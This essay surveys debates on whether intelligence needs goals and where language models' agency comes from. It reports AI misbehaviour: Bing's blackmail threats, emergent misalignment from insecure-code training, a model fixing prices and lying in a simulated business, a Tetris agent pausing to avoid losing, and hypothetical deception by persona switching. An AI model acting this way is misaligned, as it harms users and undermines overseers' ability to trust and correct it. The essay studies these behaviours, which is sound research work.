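In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and concluded that what most of them have in common is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To turn this into mathematics, they describe an agent that receives observations and a reward from its environment and responds with actions. The reward stands in for the goal. One environment might reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle, so the same agent can face any number of tasks. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) states their formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

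Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's average total reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. Simple environments therefore count most, just as short programs do in Solomonoff's predictor. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 0.001, so an agent that earns 0.6 there adds about 0.0006 to its score.

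No general procedure can compute K, so the measure is unsuitable for testing real systems directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Only the predictor learns about the environment.

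Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. A predictor that has learned this from earlier tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.64, one head 0.32 and no heads 0.04. It wins nothing until a program, which can be a single line of code, turns these probabilities into guesses. A program that samples from them will win 51% of the rounds, and one that always guesses the most likely number will win 64%, which is the best possible result. The score therefore depends on both the predictor and the program.

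A high score does not require an internal preference either. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), the definition puts no restrictions on how the agent works inside, and only requires it to produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal. Legg and Hutter allow that a system without any objective could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Language models are a counterexample, because a person who asks one a hard question supplies the objective and can observe and use the answer.

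Richard Sutton goes further in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and says a system without one merely behaves. When Patel suggests that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replies that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence those tokens. porby would agree, but concludes that a very capable system can lack goals, whereas Sutton concludes that language models are not intelligent.

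A model that solves an open problem in mathematics is no less useful or dangerous if Sutton doesn't call it intelligent. He takes his definition of intelligence from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition doesn't specify whose goals matter. In a LessWrong discussion of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commenter points out that the goals need not belong to the intelligent system, since we can imagine an intelligent servant. The discussion also includes the reverse case of bacteria, which pursue food and avoid hazards without being intelligent.

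Sutton also makes a claim about learning that does not depend on definitions. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a language model cannot discover from experience that it said the wrong thing. Pretraining does have a standard of correctness, the token that came next, but it only concerns what somebody wrote. It does not show the model what would have happened if it had said something else, so Sutton is right that pretraining omits something that learning from experience provides.

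However, prediction has a large role in Sutton's own account of an intelligent agent. The agent needs a model of what each action will lead to, and Sutton says it learns this model from everything it observes, of which reward is a small but crucial part. Even if he is right that an agent must have a goal, most of its knowledge could come from prediction.

### Money pumps and consistent preferences

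Some writers expect advanced systems to acquire goals because a system with inconsistent preferences can lose money by acting on them. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay £1 to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea and £100. A trader swaps its tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea, charging £1 each time. The system then has its tea back but only £97, and after 33 such rounds it has £1 left.

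Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that an advanced system would not let anyone exploit it like this, so its preferences must be consistent, and a system with consistent preferences maximises expected utility. The last step relies on theorems, of which the best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, and assumes four conditions:

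- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the system prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting N instead.

If all four hold, there is a utility function U such that the system prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected U. The system in the example violates transitivity, so no utility function fits its preferences among the drinks.

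The theorem assumes that the system has preferences, so it cannot show that a next-token predictor has or will acquire them. A system can also be competent without meeting the theorem's conditions. Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from a system's choices. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) notes that current AI agents do not satisfy the assumptions of either theorem.

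The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the loaded die did, if the function can depend on everything that happens, not just on how things end up. The swaps above look foolish only if we assume that the system cares about nothing but its drink and its money. A train passenger who pays three £1 fares and ends up back at the first station was not irrational if they wanted the ride. To get from consistency to a goal about the world, we must assume that the system's utility depends on states of the world, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

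In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. The theorems don't imply that a system which violates their conditions will lose money, so that claim needs a separate argument. Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness condition. Suppose a system has no preference between a book and a concert ticket. It prefers the book with £5 to the book alone, but still has no preference between the book with £5 and the ticket. (If it were exactly indifferent between the book and the ticket, an extra £5 would make it prefer the book.) Someone offers it the ticket in exchange for the book and £5, and then offers the book alone in exchange for the ticket. If the system accepts both offers, it loses £5. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps the ticket,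 and nobody can exploit it in this way, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that the argument fails, because even if we expect an advanced system to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it maximised expected utility. A system with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades in the right order, which may never happen. Removing every possible inconsistency could also leave the system worse off than accepting an occasional loss.

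Consistency still matters for a system that already has preferences about outcomes. If a company retrains a trading system every time the system loses money, it will probably become harder to exploit, and its choices may come closer to maximising expected profit. But the company chose profit as the objective before the training began.

### Does open-ended discovery need goals?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that a system cannot build a company over several years or invent a new field of science by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that will fulfil them. The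 other is imitation, which means doing what a skilled person would do.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that this also explains why they are usually mild. He points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When a model learns that the next letter in a text is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" itself. Hearing speech teaches a person which sounds to expect, but speaking requires commands to their own mouth, and people copy others only when they want to. They may try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, but avoid it if someone they despise does. A pretrained model needs no such desire to imitate. People who behave kindly in its training text are usually not preparing to betray anyone, so a model that continues the text will usually go on being kind.

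Byrnes argues that training on human feedback preserves this advantage. Suppose that 45% of a base model's behaviour is reliably kind, 5% is kind only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and 50% is rude or incoherent. (These percentages are illustrative, since he gives only a schematic diagram.) Feedback that favours kindness removes the rude and incoherent half, leaving behaviour that is 90% reliably kind and 10% falsely kind. The ratio is still nine to one, because the people giving feedback could not tell the two apart. Byrnes expects this ratio to get worse when developers reward success at difficult tasks, since lying and cheating can also bring success.

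Byrnes illustrates how much pretraining contributes with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained network would write a correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining accounts for 156 of the roughly 164 bits of total improvement. However, the other 8 bits matter more in practice than their share suggests. A project that needed five such proofs would succeed once in 10¹⁵ attempts if each proof had a 0.1% chance, but about once in 400 if each had a 30% chance. Byrnes also relies on findings by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du, which may not carry over to the leading systems.

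Byrnes considers consequentialism dangerous because a system searching for any way to achieve its objective will ignore whatever the objective leaves out. He cites a program that had to avoid losing at Tetris and paused the game indefinitely. He argues that a penalty for lying can likewise teach a system to avoid being caught. He therefore expects either that language models will continue to rely on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, or that developers will find a way to take them further. He thinks going further will require consequentialism and make the models ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

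In the discussion below his 2026 essay, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual environment for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking for the kind of progress that people have made since 30,000 BC. People had essentially the same brains then, and they went on to invent writing, science and industry without any training data from outside. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not do anything comparable.

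The models would need somewhere to store their discoveries. If they kept them as notes in the prompt, they would have to work with whole fields of knowledge that were missing from their weights. Byrnes compares this to training a model before anyone had invented linear algebra, then expecting it to master matrices, eigenvectors and dual spaces from notes alone. He concludes that the weights would have to change, so something would have to determine which new ideas to train on. If the models trained on whatever seemed right to them, they would sometimes train on mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them. Byrnes argues that to keep making progress, they would need to select ideas and strategies by their consequences, which means having an objective. The influence of human text would fade as this training continued. If every decade in the box added as much training as the original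 pretraining, pretraining would make up 1% of the total after 990 years.

Commenters challenge several steps of this argument. One argues that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent things too. If the models in the box invent nothing, the commenter says, they are not imitating people well enough. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but not the process by which the person learned it. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people studying category theory would learn the subject and the common misconceptions about it, but not how to invent a new field.

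Byrnes presents no experiment to support this claim. Lampinen and colleagues built a small network that learned by imitation alone how to experiment, which is some evidence against the claim. But the network's tasks were nothing like creating a new field.

Another commenter doubts that imitation and consequentialism are the only possibilities, because people also learn from observations that surprise them, which doesn't look like imitation and need not involve a risky goal. This is a strong reply, because prediction error could provide the test that Byrnes says is missing. The models could run experiments in their virtual environment and train on the results, which a false theory would tend to predict badly. A proof checker could reject invalid theorems. Byrnes's argument that errors would build up, like LeCun's argument about long tasks, depends on how well the system can correct its errors.

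These tests would not determine which experiments the models should run or which theorems they should prove, though. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether it is of "2 + 2 = 4" or a major new theorem. To make thousands of years of progress, the models would need some standard for what is worth finding out, and applying it would mean choosing actions partly for their expected results. The standard might concern only knowledge, but a system seeking knowledge could still have a use for more computing power.

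The influence of pretraining would not necessarily fade either. One commenter suggests that developers could keep training the model to have a good character throughout training. If this made up 10% of every update, its share would stay at about 10% however long training continued. The commenter thinks the model's character would more likely than not survive, but is less confident about superintelligence. It is unknown whether 10% would be enough, because training on success might teach the model to appear good only in the situations that the character training covers.

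Human beings are the most obvious counterexample to Byrnes's claim about ruthlessness. They make long-term plans and have built a civilisation, yet most of them care about other people. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks that an equivalent for AI probably exists but that nobody yet knows how to build it. His argument therefore better supports the claim that open-ended discovery requires goals than the claim that those goals must be ruthless.

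Byrnes says what evidence would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable answers and still got a system that was not ruthless. He might also be confused if reinforcement learning led to results with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, even with the best possible sampling. Solving a problem that no human had solved would not be enough to meet this second test, because the solution might still have been fairly likely under the base model.

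### Why companies build agents

Even if an advanced system doesn't need goals, companies might build goal-directed systems because such systems are more profitable. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), in response to proposals to build only "tools", which give people information and leave the decisions to them.

One of Gwern's reasons is that people slow a system down. Suppose a job takes a machine an hour and involves 20 decisions. If a person must spend 15 minutes approving each decision, the job takes six hours. A company that lets the machine decide will finish five hours earlier, and its competitors will be tempted to do the same.

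His other reason is that agents can also be better at the intellectual part of the work. A good answer often depends on choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to do next. A system that learns from the results of such choices should outperform one that only processes the data it is given. Reasoning models are an example, since reinforcement learning rewards them for sequences of steps that lead to correct answers.

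A good tool also makes an agent easy to build. If a system can recommend a user's next action, a programmer can put it in the same kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent.

AI products sold since 2025 mostly support Gwern's prediction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents built on models that began as next-token predictors. But these companies still sell chatbots that mainly answer questions, often using the same models, so agents have not replaced tools.

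Byrnes expects the incentives to become much stronger. He notes that Jeff Bezos has made about $250 billion, and calculates that 100 AI systems with the same abilities could make $25 trillion over 20 years by starting companies. This calculation ignores that the systems would compete for customers. But even a small fraction of that sum would be enough to make companies try to build such systems.

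Customers want these agents to complete particular tasks, not to have lasting preferences about the future. Someone who asks Codex to fix a bug wants it to fix the bug and then stop. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that people will refuse to buy unsafe agents, so companies will have to make them behave better. This should work for faults that customers notice, but less well for faults that are rare or mainly harm other people. Commercial pressure therefore favours systems that can pursue goals over long periods, and it gives developers some reason, though perhaps not enough, to keep those goals under the user's control.

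Gwern's argument is a forecast of what people will choose to build and doesn't show that intelligence itself requires goals. Governments or companies could limit agents, but they would give up some of the advantages agents offer.

### Why a world model does not imply a goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. It does not prove the converse, that a predictor which understands the world well enough must be an agent.

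The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A goal can be either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent only has to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

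The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it is good at its job, its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. To find out how often an action opens a door, we give the agent a choice between two goals, for the door to open at most k times in 100 attempts or for it to open more than k times. If a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, the door must open about 30% of the time. We can work this out without examining the agent's activations.

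For imperfect agents, the error in the estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If n is 10,001 instead, the error is at most about 0.007. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible (δ = 0.9) on goals that long must have a fairly accurate model, because the error is at most about 0.02. Agents can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error could be almost five times P.

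Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, so the need for a world model comes from goals with several steps.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about their failure rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. In partly observed environments, there are limits to what an observer can recover. For example,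 if all states look the same to the agent, its best choices do not depend on the probabilities, so an observer cannot work out the probabilities from those choices.

The converse, that any system with a world model must be goal-directed, does not follow. Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two older problems, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a system's goal from a world model and the system's behaviour. The new theorem derives the world model from the goal and the behaviour. In each case, finding one of the three requires the other two, so a world model alone does not determine a goal or a way of behaving.

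Even the general agents in the theorem need not have goals of their own. They receive a goal as input and choose actions that suit it, so their behaviour changes with the input, just as a language model's behaviour changes with the prompt. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent uses its world model to plan. It shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in that model.

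However, turning a good world model into an agent can be easy in principle. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to work out how to achieve any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. In practice, the search for a good plan may be very expensive, and a language model's knowledge of the world is often incomplete. But a developer who has a sufficiently good predictor and enough computing power has already done much of the work of building a capable agent. (Some researchers hope to stop at the predictor for exactly this reason.)

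### What pretraining refutes

Pretraining shows that a system can acquire broad abilities without a reward from the start. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and in 2020 it could answer questions on many subjects, translate between languages and pick up new tasks from examples. It came before chatbots filled the web with text from reward-trained models, so such text can't explain its abilities.

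The most demanding work may still require goals. No base model has founded a field of science or run a company for years, and the systems that solved open mathematics problems had been trained further after pretraining. Someone can therefore accept what prediction has achieved and still expect open-ended discovery to require a system that chooses actions for their consequences. They can also expect companies to build such systems even if discovery does not require them.

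## Where does the agency of language models come from?

Agents such as Codex already make plans and carry them out, although pretraining did not train their underlying models to bring about any particular outcome. The models may have learned this agency from their training text, which is full of people pursuing goals. In that case, the goals belong to characters the model can write, much as a novelist can write a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Alternatively, post-training may have given the model its own goals, and the character would then be a poor guide to what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation.

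### Working out who is writing

What people write depends on what they believe and want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained only on text can therefore learn to infer an author's beliefs and aims, because knowing them helps it predict the rest of the document. In one of his examples, a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 continues the story with Pat correctly predicting that both will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the model adds that this is incorrect. The model can thus distinguish a character's belief from the facts.

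Andreas also tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A-authors believe one set of statements, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe both, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. After five tokens, a linear probe could identify the author from the network's activations 98% of the time.

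If each token is one statement, and the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, nobody could do better than this. An O-author picks from each set half the time, so about 6% (2 × 0.5⁵) of O-authors' articles begin with five statements from the same set and look like the work of an A- or B-author. O-authors write a third of the articles, so the unavoidable error is about 2%.

Andreas could also control what the network wrote. When he started it from the average activations for A-authors' articles, it wrote as an A-author 89% of the time and as an O-author otherwise. The network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it has no coherent beliefs as a whole, but it can imitate an author who has them.

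He cites a similar result for real text. In 2017, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its activations indicated with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and fixing it at one extreme or the other made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network had learned to represent a very simple aim, wanting to praise a product, from text alone.

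### Simulators and personas

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators. On this view, the model is a rule for how a text and the personas in it develop. The model need not have a persona's goals, just as the laws of physics govern a politician's movements without having the politician's ambitions. For example, a model can write a scene in which a detective and a thief both have convincing plans, and it will continue the scene whichever of them fails.

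*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot built on a base model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a character. Many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new sentence makes some more likely and others less likely.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which the chatbot has to think of an object for the user to guess. Suppose the chatbot's answers so far fit an apple, a tomato and a cherry, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot might name the apple. If the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name the tomato instead. A person who had really chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

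Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could commit to a choice by recording it in notes that the user cannot see. Current reasoning models already write a good deal before they answer, and some models choose a rhyme before they write it. The lack of commitment therefore comes from a particular way of running a model and need not apply to every system built on a predictor.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues interpret such outbursts as role play rather than as signs of the model's true self. Stories about rejected lovers and rogue AI systems are common in the training text, so the model is likely to play those characters when a conversation starts to resemble such a story. They conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or agency of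 its own, although a persona can act as if it had them. But a blackmail threat can harm its recipient even if the sender is playing a role, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction "starts to look a little moot" once a chatbot can send emails.

### Objections to the simulator account

A language model develops a text step by step, and at each step it only has to produce the next token's probabilities. It does not have to contain a working copy of the world or of an author's mind and run it forward, so the word "simulator" can suggest too much. The experiments with taxi routes and planets found that networks may make these predictions using faulty maps or geometric shortcuts.

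The model's abilities are also not limited to those of its characters. Some texts, as Yudkowsky's examples show, are harder to predict than to write, so a good predictor may need abilities that none of its characters has. A model that plays a mediocre chemist may be capable of better chemistry than the character.

A more serious problem is that role play can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Whether a chatbot lies or tells the truth, it can be described as playing a character who would do so. The utility function fitted to a loaded die was uninformative for the same reason. To be useful, the account must predict which character a model will play and what that character will do.

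The training objective does not guarantee that a trained model is a neutral simulator, because a preference that doesn't change the model's predictions on the training data would not raise the loss. Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models, so their argument does not cover what reinforcement learning may add.

### How post-training might select a persona

Marks and colleagues extend the account to post-trained assistants. According to their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In this model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so we can try to predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains.

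Suppose a model gives a probability of 5% to the Assistant being a malicious coder and 95% to it being a careful one. A malicious coder writes insecure code 60% of the time, and a careful one 2% of the time. If the model then trains on one sample of insecure code and updates by Bayes' rule,

P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%

A second sample raises the probability to 98%. Malicious people do other bad things besides writing insecure code, so the model should become more likely to express malice on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests later expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

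If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, a careful coder might also have written it. Suppose careful and malicious coders both write it 90% of the time when asked. Then the code is not evidence of malice, and the probability of malice stays at 5%. When experiments added such a request to the training prompts, the models did not become broadly misaligned, even though they trained on essentially the same code.

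Other results fit the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the early 1880s. Another model was trained on many statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

The result on insecure code is less decisive than the calculation suggests, because the calculation leaves out careless programmers. Suppose the model initially assigns probabilities of 5% to a malicious coder, 45% to a careless one and 50% to a careful one, and that careless coders write insecure code 40% of the time. One insecure sample then raises the probability of malice to only 14%, and the probability of carelessness to 82%. If the trained models had merely become sloppy, the persona selection model could have explained that too. The probability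 of malice depends heavily on whether the training examples look like accidents or sabotage. The result with bird names is stronger evidence, since few modern writers use those names. Even so, predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations made afterwards.

Evidence from inside the models is less open to interpretation. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The feature became more active in versions of the model with emergent misalignment, and adjusting it strengthened or weakened the misalignment. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activations that encodes how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful,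 professional people. Both results suggest that post-training reuses characters from pretraining. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to recognise than new ones.

Pretraining data also influence which kinds of assistant post-training can produce. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. Marks and colleagues also report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text about AI systems behaving badly, the resulting assistants behaved worse after post-training, and that increasing the share about AI systems behaving well had the opposite effect.

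### When training goes beyond the evidence

In its strictest form, the account treats post-training as pure conditioning, so that the finished assistant is still a predictor with revised beliefs about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong. One reason why it could fail lies in the penalty that developers often apply for departing from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of β, the best possible model for a reward R gives each option a new probability

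P_new ∝ P_old × exp(R / β)

This matches Bayes' rule if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the evidence's probability under each option. A smaller β is equivalent to counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the Assistant is malicious. Counting it once raises a 5% probability of malice to 9.5%. A β of 0.1 is equivalent to counting it ten times, which multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰ and raises the probability to 98%. Training could therefore turn an ordinary character into a much more extreme one than the evidence supports.

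This formula describes an ideal result, and real training stops before reaching it. But it shows that starting with a good predictor does not guarantee an accurate Bayesian update.

### The coin-toss experiment

Marks and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version in a case where the right prediction is obvious. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. In one version, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which earlier tests had identified as one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message ends before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

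The researchers then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five less preferred ones. They used each of the 25 pairs twice, swapping heads and tails the second time, for a total of 50 prompts. For each prompt, they rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to one. The base model typically gave about 50% to each outcome, while the post-trained model gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. Because heads and tails were swapped, a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain this result, and the comparison with the base model indicates that post-training caused it.

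In this experiment, the model was completing the user's message. Post-training concentrates on the Assistant's replies, so its effects had spread to text it was not meant to shape.

They had also made the model a worse predictor. In the water-supply example, the rescaled probability of heads is 88/89 (about 99%). For a fair coin, this forecast has an average loss of 2.25, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. A system that only estimated how the coin would land would have no reason to give up so much accuracy. This is evidence that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor.

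Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events generally turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, including the words of other characters.

The example could also have a narrower explanation, since post-training teaches models to avoid harmful text and "tails" makes harmful text more likely to follow. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the opening of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon. It changed the subject every time, even though the document was not a conversation with an assistant. Testing pairs of harmless tasks would help distinguish a general preference from an aversion to harm. A more demanding test would use longer stories, like the one about the salesperson,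 and check whether the model keeps steering them towards the preferred outcome, which a bias about a single word would not explain.

The experiment used one model family, and the 50 prompts reused the same ten tasks, so they are not 50 independent tests. It also compared a base model with the finished model, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning or another part of post-training caused the change.

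### Does the model have aims of its own?

Post-trained models can behave ruthlessly when a task seems to call for it. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business and maximise its profits, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where such behaviour comes from.

One extreme view is that the model is a neutral simulator even after post-training, and all the agency belongs to the Assistant. The model would be like an operating system, and a ruthless businessperson it simulates would be like a program running on it. This view fits the way post-trained models continue ordinary text. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a data file and completed the file, as a base model might, instead of writing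 a poem. In one study that compared the features of base and post-trained models, under 1% were specific to the post-trained ones. Many such features concern typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing requests.

The coin-toss experiment is evidence against the strictest version of this view, but it could be consistent with a looser one. Post-training might add a few simple mechanisms, such as a filter for harmful content, and allow the Assistant's traits to influence other characters, without giving the model any new ability to pursue goals.

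An intermediate view is that the model has a mechanism that chooses between personas and in effect pursues a goal that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, so the system would deceive the user without either persona lying. A researcher looking for signs of lying in the active persona might then find nothing.

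The same could happen with a model trained to keep users engaged. It might search through its personas for one that holds a particular user's attention, although none of the personas cares about engagement. These thought experiments show how a very simple mechanism could direct much more sophisticated characters. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to have a goal we could predict from the training, and to generalise poorly to situations unlike those in training.

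At the other end of the range is the view that the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. People who hold this view often call the model a "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and draw the Assistant as a mask that it wears. Such agency is possible in principle, because AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go without reading about people, so its agency could not have come from a persona. The coin-toss result is also compatible with this view, but the poem about cats is some evidence against it, since we might expect a model with strong aims of its own to show them outside conversations.

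Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect agency to stay mostly with the persona. First, if post-training mainly draws out existing abilities, it has little opportunity to build a new agent. Second, a model that can already simulate people with goals can easily use that ability to meet the demands of post-training, so gradient descent will probably adapt it before developing a separate one. They compare this to how evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

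Both reasons could weaken as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues say the persona account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably, but they base this on impression rather than measurement. They remain uncertain which view is right.

It may also become harder to distinguish the persona from the model. Suppose developers begin with an honest Assistant and then reward it heavily for finishing difficult tasks. Training might gradually change its idea of honesty to allow convenient omissions, then small lies, until its character no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining data. Knowledge of human characters would then no longer help us predict what the Assistant would do, even though no second agent was hiding behind it. In 2026, agents trained with rewards pursued aims that nobody had authorised, and we cannot tell from their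 behaviour alone which of these accounts is correct.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers can measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is without settling where its agency comes from. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The paper therefore measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

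Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We should not assume that the mouse is perfect, so we use a formula that allows for different levels of competence:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

A β of zero gives random movement, and larger values give more reliable pursuit of the cheese. The best fit is a β of about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability of the mouse's choices is then

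0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice between two directions gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because its behaviour would be just as predictable from the cheese's location.

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides. After 20 such choices, the logarithms add up to about 3.9, so the mouse's behaviour would typically favour the goal over random movement by about 47 to 1. Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, because a different value of β then gives the same probabilities. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A model in pretraining therefore scores zero for goals about what the recorded text says, because its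 predictions cannot change that text.

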